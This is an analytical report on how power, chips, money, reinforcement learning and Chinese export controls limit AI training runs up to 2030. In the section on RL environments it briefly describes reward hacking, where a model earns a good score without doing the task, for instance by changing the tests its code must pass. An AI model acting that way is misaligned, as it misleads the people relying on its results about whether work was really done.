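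Chips make poor collateral if they lose value faster than the borrower repays. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If old racks lost value at that rate, their price would barely keep up with a loan like Anthropic's:

| Years into the lease | Debt still owed | Value of the racks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 77% |
| 2 | 63% | 59% |
| 3 | 44% | 46% |
| 4 | 22% | 35% |

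This assumes a five-year loan for the full price at 6%. During the shortage of early 2026, old chips held their value much better. A glut would make them lose value faster, and November's rent cuts suggest one could start quickly. In a sponsored article on The Information's site, Nick Robbins of the cloud company CoreWeave says that chips released years ago earn strong returns well past their expected life. CoreWeave borrows against its chips, so it benefits if lenders believe this.

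Developers' commitments have also run ahead of their revenue. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, about 80% of which it must pay whatever happens, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). MarketWatch's higher figure of $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic may never make. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so its revenue would need to grow by half just to cover those payments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

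OpenAI faces a similar test but has put off its stock market listing until next year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW of capacity in 2027, renting it would cost $120–180 billion a year at typical rates.

The size of the economy limits what the industry as a whole can spend. Investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Worldwide AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Sustaining fourfold annual growth in the leading developers' computing would eventually require capex to more than double each year, and even exact doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean $8 trillion in 2030. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures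 (actual and consensus)* instead shows the Wall Street consensus rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

### How large a run can a budget buy?

Bernstein's $35 billion for a gigawatt of GB200s buys about 7e27 FLOP in 100 days. If clusters become 30% more cost-effective each year from 2025, the same money will buy 3.7 times as much in 2030. The cluster would then cost:

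| Run in 2030 | Finished in 100 days | Finished in 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2e29 FLOP | $270B | $90B |
| 9e29 FLOP (median chip limit) | $1.2 trillion | $410B |

The 30% rate is a historical average, and a long memory shortage could lower it. Still, Anthropic raised more in November than the cheapest of these clusters would cost. The $270 billion cluster would require one to two years of a large cloud company's capex at 2026 levels, or loans several times the size of Anthropic's and a supplier willing to back them. A 9e29 FLOP run in 100 days would require about as much money as Wall Street expects the largest cloud companies to spend on everything in 2030.

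## How does reinforcement learning change the limits?

The limits on power, chips and money are all calculated for a cluster doing pre-training, in which chips run at a steady 40% of their peak speed. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the same hardware differently, and by mid-2025 at least one developer was using about as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

### What the cluster does

An RL run repeats three steps:

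1. **Generate.** Copies of the model attempt tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. Each task gets many attempts, called rollouts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 64 per task for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025.
2. **Score.** A program checks each attempt, for example by running the repaired code against a set of tests. Ordinary processors do most of this work.
3. **Update.** The training chips change the parameters so that successful attempts become more likely, then send the new version to the copies that generate attempts.

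Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes 6, as in pre-training. So if the developer trains on every attempt, training accounts for three-quarters of the arithmetic.

Generating samples seems to take more chip time than updating the model. *RL Environments*, an online guide, cites an estimate by the infrastructure company Introl that generating samples takes about 80% of the compute in RL from human feedback, an older form of the method. If that means chip time, the generating chips do a quarter of the arithmetic in four-fifths of the time, so they work at about a twelfth of the speed of the updating chips. The whole cluster would then deliver only 27% of the FLOP it would in pre-training. The 1 GW site that could do 5e27 FLOP of pre-training in 72 days would do about 1.3e27 of RL in the same time. These numbers are rough, because the 80% is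 a third-hand figure for a set-up with extra models for scoring.

### RL's share of a training run

Few developers disclose how much RL they do. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) includes figures for OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, but these only illustrate what outsiders believe.

| Model | Released | RL compute relative to pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
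| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | 1% | Ord's illustration |
| DeepSeek-R1, first RL phase | January 2025 | 18% | Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1e23 FLOP |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 10% | Ord's illustration |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | xAI's launch chart |

The DeepSeek percentage is Epoch AI's estimate as a share of the compute used to pre-train V3, the model R1 was built on. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3e24 FLOP.

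Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) tenfold every four months. If RL started at 1% of pre-training compute in September 2024, that pace would make the two equal by May 2025, two months before Grok 4 came out. RL could grow that fast only because it started so small. Increasing RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute makes the whole run 9% larger, but a tenfold increase from 100% makes it 5.5 times as large. Once RL matches pre-training, it can grow no faster than the supply of chips allows.

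### Spreading rollouts over many sites

Sites that share a pre-training run have to combine their gradients every few seconds. A site that only generates rollouts needs a new copy of the parameters after each update and sends back finished text.

The model in Epoch AI's 10 GW design has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a copy is 1.15 petabits, which a 1 Tbps link can deliver in 19 minutes to a site generating attempts for reinforcement learning. The site can keep generating with the previous version while it waits. The pre-training network in that design needs links 6,000 times as fast. The site sends back very little data. Sixty-four attempts of 500,000 tokens each come to about 2 gigabits, even at 8 bytes per token.

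If rollouts take 80% of the chip time, a 5 GW run needs only about 1 GW in one place for the updates, which New Carlisle can already draw. The other 4 GW can come from almost anywhere. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 250 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with more needed for the rollouts, so a site of a few megawatts could contribute. Power therefore limits RL much less than it limits pre-training, though a developer still has to pre-train the model.

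### Memory matters more than peak speed

To produce one token, a chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. Each second, an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes and do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. At 8 bits, a parameter is one byte and needs two operations, so reading it takes about 300 times as long as doing the arithmetic.

Chips make up for this by working on many attempts at once, so that one read of the parameters serves them all. An H100 would need to work on about 300 at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. But each attempt has its own cache, a stored summary of the text so far, which the chip has to hold in memory and read for every new token. When attempts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the caches fill the memory long before the chip reaches 300 attempts.

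Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as its H100, but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and 43% more memory bandwidth, according to GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*. Nvidia says the H200 generates text up to 1.9 times as fast, even though both chips count as one H100-equivalent.

RL therefore increases demand for high-bandwidth memory, which was already the scarcest component of AI chips in 2026. If chip designers respond by putting more memory on each chip, the same supply of memory is enough for fewer chips.

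### Tasks replace text

During RL, the model writes its own training text, so the size of the web no longer matters directly. The developer instead needs tasks, simulated workplaces called environments where the model attempts them, and a reliable way to score the results. SemiAnalysis describes environments that copy Slack, Salesforce, Gmail and cloud terminals. Builders can combine several so that, for example, a model in the middle of a coding job gets a message asking for a different feature.

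Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. One of the main worries was reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by changing the tests its code is supposed to pass. Builders need many rounds of revision to prevent this, and quality is hard to maintain as more people write tasks. Barber and Denain also cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025.

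Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives a way to estimate how many tasks a $1 billion compute budget would cover. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, the compute for that task costs $480 per training run. Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400, so $1 billion would cover about 417,000 tasks. Mechanize argues that a developer who spends that much on compute for a task should be willing to pay a high price for a good one, because bad tasks waste the compute. Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it has a financial interest in this argument.

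Suppose a task costs $2,400 to buy, as much as the compute spent on it. Then $1 billion buys about 400,000 tasks, and the size of the RL run follows from:

RL compute = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × 8 × active parameters

The 8 is the sum of 2 operations for generating and 6 for updating. With 4 trillion active parameters, as in the 10 GW design:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | RL compute |
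|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 64 | 500,000 | 4e26 FLOP |
| 400,000 | 640 | 500,000 | 4e27 FLOP |
| 400,000 | 640 | 5 million | 4e28 FLOP |
| 4 million | 640 | 5 million | 4e29 FLOP |

The figure in the first row is a little less than Grok 4's total. Reaching 2e29 FLOP with RL would take roughly ten times as many tasks, ten times as many attempts at each, and attempts ten times as long. A model presumably learns less from each repeated attempt, as it does from repeated text, and more attempts give it more chances to find flaws in a scoring program. The figures also depend on the price per task, which could be far below $2,400 if models learn to write good tasks themselves.

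### Long tasks and the calendar

Longer attempts use more compute per task, but they also take longer to finish. A model writes one token after another, and extra chips let it make more attempts at once without making any single attempt much faster. If the developer waits for each set of attempts before updating the model, the length of an attempt limits the number of updates. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second:

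| Tokens per attempt | Time per attempt | Updates in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8 minutes | 17,000 |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 1,700 |
| 5 million | 14 hours | 170 |

Meta updated Llama 3.1 more than a million times. RL may need far fewer updates, since each can draw on a very large set of attempts, but 170 updates leave little room for the model to build on what it has learned. Tools make the problem worse, because a model that compiles a large program or runs a simulation has to wait for it to finish.

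Developers can loosen this limit in several ways. They can start new attempts before the old ones end, which keeps the chips busy, although some of the attempts then come from an outdated version of the model. They can have each chip work on fewer attempts at a time, which speeds up each attempt but lowers total output. They can also split a task among several copies of the model working in parallel, which shortens the task and, as Mechanize notes, can use even more compute.

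The time limit affects larger models more. Epoch AI points out that they need more time and compute to run in their environments, and it gives this as part of its explanation for GPT-5.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had usually made each new GPT about 100 times as large as the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to keep to that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI probably used less pre-training compute for it than for GPT-4.5.

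According to Epoch AI, most language models until late 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New RL methods then made post-training so effective that a developer could match an existing model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training.

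OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or kept training a smaller model until its total computing matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that scale would have taken many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and more high-quality tasks than OpenAI had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were winning coding customers. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. OpenAI still spent more on developing GPT-5 as a whole than GPT-4.5, since its projected R&D computing nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion.

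In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because easy gains from post-training would soon run out and OpenAI was adding chips quickly. It said that shortages of text or RL environments could prove the prediction wrong. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranking of general capabilities, but OpenAI does not disclose its training compute, so the prediction remains unresolved.

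The evidence from other developers is limited. If Patel's description of Anthropic's Mythos is right, the model's pre-training alone may have taken more compute than both stages of Grok 4's training combined, and at least one developer had returned to larger pre-training runs by 2026.

### How far can RL scale?

Even if a developer finds enough tasks, the extra compute may not be worth much. Ord makes the best-known version of this argument, using charts that OpenAI published for its own models. It runs as follows:

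1. On a mathematics test, o1's score rose from about 33% to 66% as OpenAI increased RL compute 100-fold. Letting the finished model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%.
2. RL therefore needs 10,000 times as much compute to produce the gain that 100 times as much thinking produces. A later chart for o3 fits this, with a score that rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.
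3. Earlier research suggests that a 100-fold increase in pre-training, the step between successive GPT generations, is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in thinking.
4. By the same ratio, RL would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation.

Ord concludes that RL seemed to give large gains for little compute only while it was a tiny part of total training compute. In the first version of his essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected one more tenfold increase in RL after GPT-5 that would add little to the total. A month later he allowed for "another jump or two" from scaling RL 10 or 100 times further.

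Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000 figure rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with little detail. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments at far smaller scale than o1, performance improved more than twice as fast with each increase in compute under a method called Scaled RL as under GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of total costs, and much of the work since has gone into new subjects rather than higher scores in mathematics.

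More thinking time is often the cheaper way to solve problems a model can already solve. The counterargument is that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of thinking, and that a comparison of slopes on one test leaves this out.

The disagreement matters a great deal for a run of 2e29 FLOP. If Grok 4 split its 5e26 FLOP evenly between pre-training and RL, a developer using 2e29 FLOP for RL would use 800 times as much RL compute as Grok 4 did. The table shows the increase in pre-training compute that would give the same gain, assuming the slopes hold over the whole range.

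| Use of 800 times as much compute | Worth the same as |
|---|---|
| RL at Ord's rate | 9 times as much pre-training |
| RL with twice the slope | 90 times as much pre-training |
| Pre-training, with enough text | 800 times as much pre-training |

Even in the more hopeful case, RL remains well behind pre-training, so a developer with enough good text would spend most of such a run's compute on pre-training. When text runs short, RL is worth more than the table suggests, because repeating old text also has poor returns.

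Ord's other concern is that RL improves models mainly by teaching them to think for longer, which makes every answer more expensive. Epoch AI expects this added expense to shrink, since the cost of a given level of performance has been falling roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

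### Customers and rollouts use the same chips

A chip does the same work when it generates a rollout as when it serves a customer. It processes a prompt and generates tokens, pausing when the model calls a tool. The two workloads have become more alike as customers use models as agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that agentic work now dominates the traffic AI companies serve.

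A developer can move chips between serving customers and generating RL rollouts within hours, without the tightly linked cluster that pre-training requires. If half of a developer's chips serve customers but sit idle a third of the time, rollouts could use that idle time, which equals a sixth of the developer's total capacity. A run that already uses a quarter of the chips would gain two-thirds more chip time.

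Customer demand, however, raises the cost of rollouts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When capacity is short, rollouts cost whatever the chips could have earned from customers. At Mechanize's $15 per million tokens, the 64 attempts at a single task displace $480 of sales, while on idle chips they cost little more than electricity.

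### What a FLOP count leaves out

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models as agents) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Both figures compare all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agentic inference capacity.

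Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. The result depends on memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic speed. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 can serve as many agents as eight H200s, a far larger advantage than it has in peak speed. The Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up half of the world's peak computing capacity by mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity to serve agents.

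The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted output. This shortfall would change the 4.6 figure only if older chips fell short by a different proportion. Growth should slow, because chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, to improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2.

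The index has no direct equivalent for RL, since updates still depend on arithmetic. But a developer that replaces H200s with GB300s gains much more in the generating step than in FLOP/s. Estimates of RL capacity based on H100-equivalents are therefore probably too low for newer clusters and too high for older ones.

RL also makes a run's size in FLOP a poorer measure of the hardware behind it. A cluster that could do 2e29 FLOP of pre-training would do about 1.3e29 if it spent half its time on RL, using the rough 27% figure. The run with RL would look a third smaller on a list of the largest runs, although it used the same chips for the same number of days. The two runs would be equal in chip-hours, but developers publish those even less often than FLOP.

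What counts as a model's training compute is also unclear when a developer has a large model write training data for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Counting it could place the small model's training run among the largest on record.

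## Do Chinese developers face different limits?

Chinese developers can get electricity more easily than American ones. But US law bars sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and China can't yet make enough of its own. The size of the largest training run in China therefore depends mostly on the supply of chips.

### How large is the gap?

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI bases these shares on customs records of AI chip imports and estimates of the chips China makes for itself.

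Customs records are unreliable when traders hide where chips are going. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would put China's total at about 2 million, a tenth of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then.

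Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) illustrates the gap with one campus in Inner Mongolia, which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has filled with its own Ascend processors. Epoch AI estimates each building's power from satellite images, as it does for US sites, and counts a building as running when the images show spinning fans. It infers the number of chips from company statements, chip supply and the share of racks reported to be in use, about 76%.

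Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, which is 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity. It also cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $32,000 at Colossus 2.

At 40% utilization, the whole campus could perform about 2e26 FLOP in 72 days, less than half the estimated training compute of Grok 4. This assumes 16-bit numbers because the Ascend 910C, one of the two chips at the site, does not natively support 8-bit arithmetic for training.

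### Controls on chips, memory and machines

The US restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. A year later the Commerce Department began judging chips by performance density instead of link speed and restricted more types of chipmaking machine, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

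The machine controls keep SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, from buying EUV machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at processes equivalent to 5 nm or older until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's 3 nm process.

Large dies are especially hard for SMIC because the chance of a defect rises with area. If 70% of its 137 mm² phone processors work, the same defect rate would give a yield of 35% for a 400 mm² die, 18% for 665 mm² and 12% for 800 mm². Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm², and TSMC reportedly made many of the dies used in these chips. Its successor, the 950, relies more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 mm².

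Memory is even scarcer. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available for each chip:

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
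| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for reading users' prompts, so they are poorly suited to training. The smuggling figures are speculative, but the Wall Street Journal also reported a target of 1.5 million chips.

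### Nvidia's chips need two governments' approval

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The rule that followed in January capped shipments at half the number sold to US customers and required testing in the US, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but kept its ban on the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

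Beijing then held up the imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. They are equivalent to two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. In 72 days, they could do about 3e27 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, six times the estimate for Grok 4. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each, enough for roughly 5e25 FLOP in the same time.

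Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should run finished models on domestic chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them and related products in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules still allow, for over $35 billion, so a lack of money is evidently not what keeps the largest Chinese companies from buying better chips.

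### Why power is easier to get

China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, compared with almost 50 GW in the US. About 280 GW of that was solar and 80 GW wind, which produce far less than their rated output on average. But the 54 GW of new coal and gas plants alone exceeded all US additions.

China also has more spare generating capacity at peak demand. At the end of 2024, its coal, gas, hydroelectric and nuclear plants had a combined capacity of about 1,940 GW, while demand that year peaked at about 1,450 GW. The 490 GW difference overstates the spare capacity, because some plants are always under repair and drought can cut hydroelectric output, as it did in Sichuan in 2022, disrupting factories. PJM, by contrast, is already short of capacity.

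China has also built long transmission lines on a scale the US has not. One line from Xinjiang in the far west to Anhui in the east carries up to 12 GW over 3,300 km, nearly twice the capacity of a corridor with two of the largest US circuits.

A government programme steers data centers towards western China, where power and land are plentiful. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* puts total investment in the programme at about $28 billion and lists two drawbacks, distance from customers and a shortage of skilled staff. The distance matters much less for training than for serving customers.

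Horinger has been slow to build despite its plentiful power. Workers cleared the land in October 2023, and the campus took 34 months to reach 170 MW. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in 17 months.

### One run on three kinds of chip

Less efficient chips need more electricity for the same training run. The table compares what a 5e27 FLOP run would need on each type of chip. A 1 GW site with GB200s can complete a run of that size in 72 days. The table assumes 8-bit training at 40% utilization for every chip.

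| | Nvidia GB200 | Nvidia H200 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 5e15 FLOP/s | 2e15 FLOP/s | 1e15 FLOP/s |
| Chips needed | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Site power per chip | 2,500 W | 1,700 W | 2,100 W |
| Site power | 1 GW | 1.7 GW | 4.3 GW |

The Ascend power figure comes from a Horinger building that Epoch AI expects to open with 950DTs in February 2028. Epoch AI projects that the building will add 135 MW of IT power for about 76,000 chips, and the figure in the table includes the usual extra 20% for cooling and losses. The H200 figure is based on the assumption that an H200 draws as much power as an H100.

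The Ascend cluster would use about 5.7 billion kWh more than the GB200 cluster over the run, which would cost about $500 million at the US data center price of 8.7 cents per kWh. The difference in chip cost is much larger: two million 950DTs would cost $40 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, compared with $16 billion for the GB200s at $40,000 each. China could supply the extra 3.3 GW from less than 1% of its margin over peak demand, but Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, a sixth of what the run needs.

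Utilization would probably be lower on the Ascend cluster, because a run on five times as many chips spends more time passing data between them and Huawei's software is less mature. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips with high-speed links. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's racks connect 72. But in Huawei's larger systems, data moving between distant chips has to share busy links. If utilization fell to 20%, the run would need four million chips and 8.6 GW of power.

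Nvidia is also improving its chips. It claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, although the gain may be smaller for training.

### Known training runs

DeepSeek's V3 model shows how a developer can train with few chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its 671 billion parameters are active for each token. A dense model of the same size would have taken 18 times as much compute to train on the same text, though it might also have been better.

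The six-operation formula gives the pre-training compute for three Chinese models with published parameter and token counts:

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8T | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3, largest version | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36T | 4.8e24 FLOP |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5T | 3.0e24 FLOP |

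Each took about 1% or less of the compute estimated for Grok 4. ByteDance and others publish less and may have trained larger models.

These runs use much less compute than China's chips allow. A company with a tenth of the country's 2 million H100-equivalents could do 5e26 to 1e27 FLOP in 72 days, depending on the precision. The chips are probably divided among too many companies and customers for a run that large. Revenue is also low. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

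DeepSeek has blamed its limits on a lack of computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the problem and that money never had been. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less training compute. The company planned to increase its pre-training compute.

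### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can also train on chips outside China, which US rules generally allowed as of April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Leading Chinese developers used Blackwell chips in other countries, according to a TechCrunch report cited in UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*.

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch's calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 72 days, 750 H100s could do about 3.7e24 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek V3.

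The limit covers linked data centers as well as single ones, so a developer can't legally avoid it by splitting a run among connected sites. It also applies to customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centers already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must treat it as a warning sign if a data center won't provide enough information about its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

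The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion next year. At $4 million for a rack of 72 GB200s, that money would buy 2.0–2.8 million H100-equivalents, two to three times Huawei's output for 2026. Some of the lost sales may have been unrelated to Chinese developers, but the forecast suggests that renting abroad had become a larger source of computing for them than Huawei's factories.

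### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have been slow to train on domestic chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), whose training documents mention Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, but it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. In December 2025 a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud said that leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia for training, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

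Meituan, a food delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were about as fast as the 910C, the cluster could do roughly 1e26 FLOP in 72 days at 40% utilization. Kimi K2, also a trillion-parameter model, took 3e24 FLOP, so the cluster would have been fast enough even at 4% utilization. The harder part is keeping 50,000 chips working together on immature software.

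### Can domestic chips close the gap by 2030?

Epoch AI does not think Chinese developers face different limits. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China supplies to Huawei would raise the share to only 11%. HBM becomes less of a problem as CXMT goes from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in computing per gigabyte of HBM.

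Epoch AI also looked at an optimistic case for 2030, in which 18 times as many Chinese wafers go to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. A developer that got a quarter of them and used them all in a 100-day run at 40% utilization could reach 2–3e28 FLOP, about a tenth of the 2e29 that Epoch AI considers feasible for the largest run. Other Chinese chipmakers, older chips and foreign chips would add to this.

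The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That fits Epoch AI's figures only if Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM are counted alone, in which case Huawei trails Nvidia nearly 200-fold in 2026. When chips with memory from all sources are counted, it trails about 25-fold. The think tank also warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, but actual sales have been far smaller.

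A Huawei executive has claimed that China has largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The newsletter cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Huawei was building three chip factories whose combined capacity would exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines. New factories would ease the shortage of processor dies but not of HBM, which is the tighter limit until about 2028.

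China's prospects are better after 2030. Huawei plans to start stacking processor dies in its AI chips that year, which would fit more transistors into each chip without EUV. A commenter on the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the US in computing after 2030, partly because it might have its own EUV machines by then. Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made EUV machines are unlikely before 2030. A new machine would also need a factory around it before it could make chips for a training run.

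## How large a run do published forecasts expect by 2030?

Most published forecasts put the largest training run of 2030 at 1e29 to 7e29 FLOP, or 200 to 1,400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Some forecasters extrapolate from the past growth of training runs or clusters. Others start from the supply of chips, or from how much they expect investors to spend.

### The forecasts side by side

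Epoch AI's 2024 figure of 2e29 FLOP for 2030 is based on extrapolating a trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8e25 FLOP to train in 2024, and six years of growth at 4.1 times a year would bring that to 1.8e29. Epoch AI then checked whether power, chips, data and communication delay would allow a run that large, and concluded that they probably would.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the trend to a training run of 1e29 FLOP on a cluster costing about $200 billion. It also describes this as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time. That multiple implies a starting point of 1e26 FLOP, which is only a fifth of Grok 4's total.

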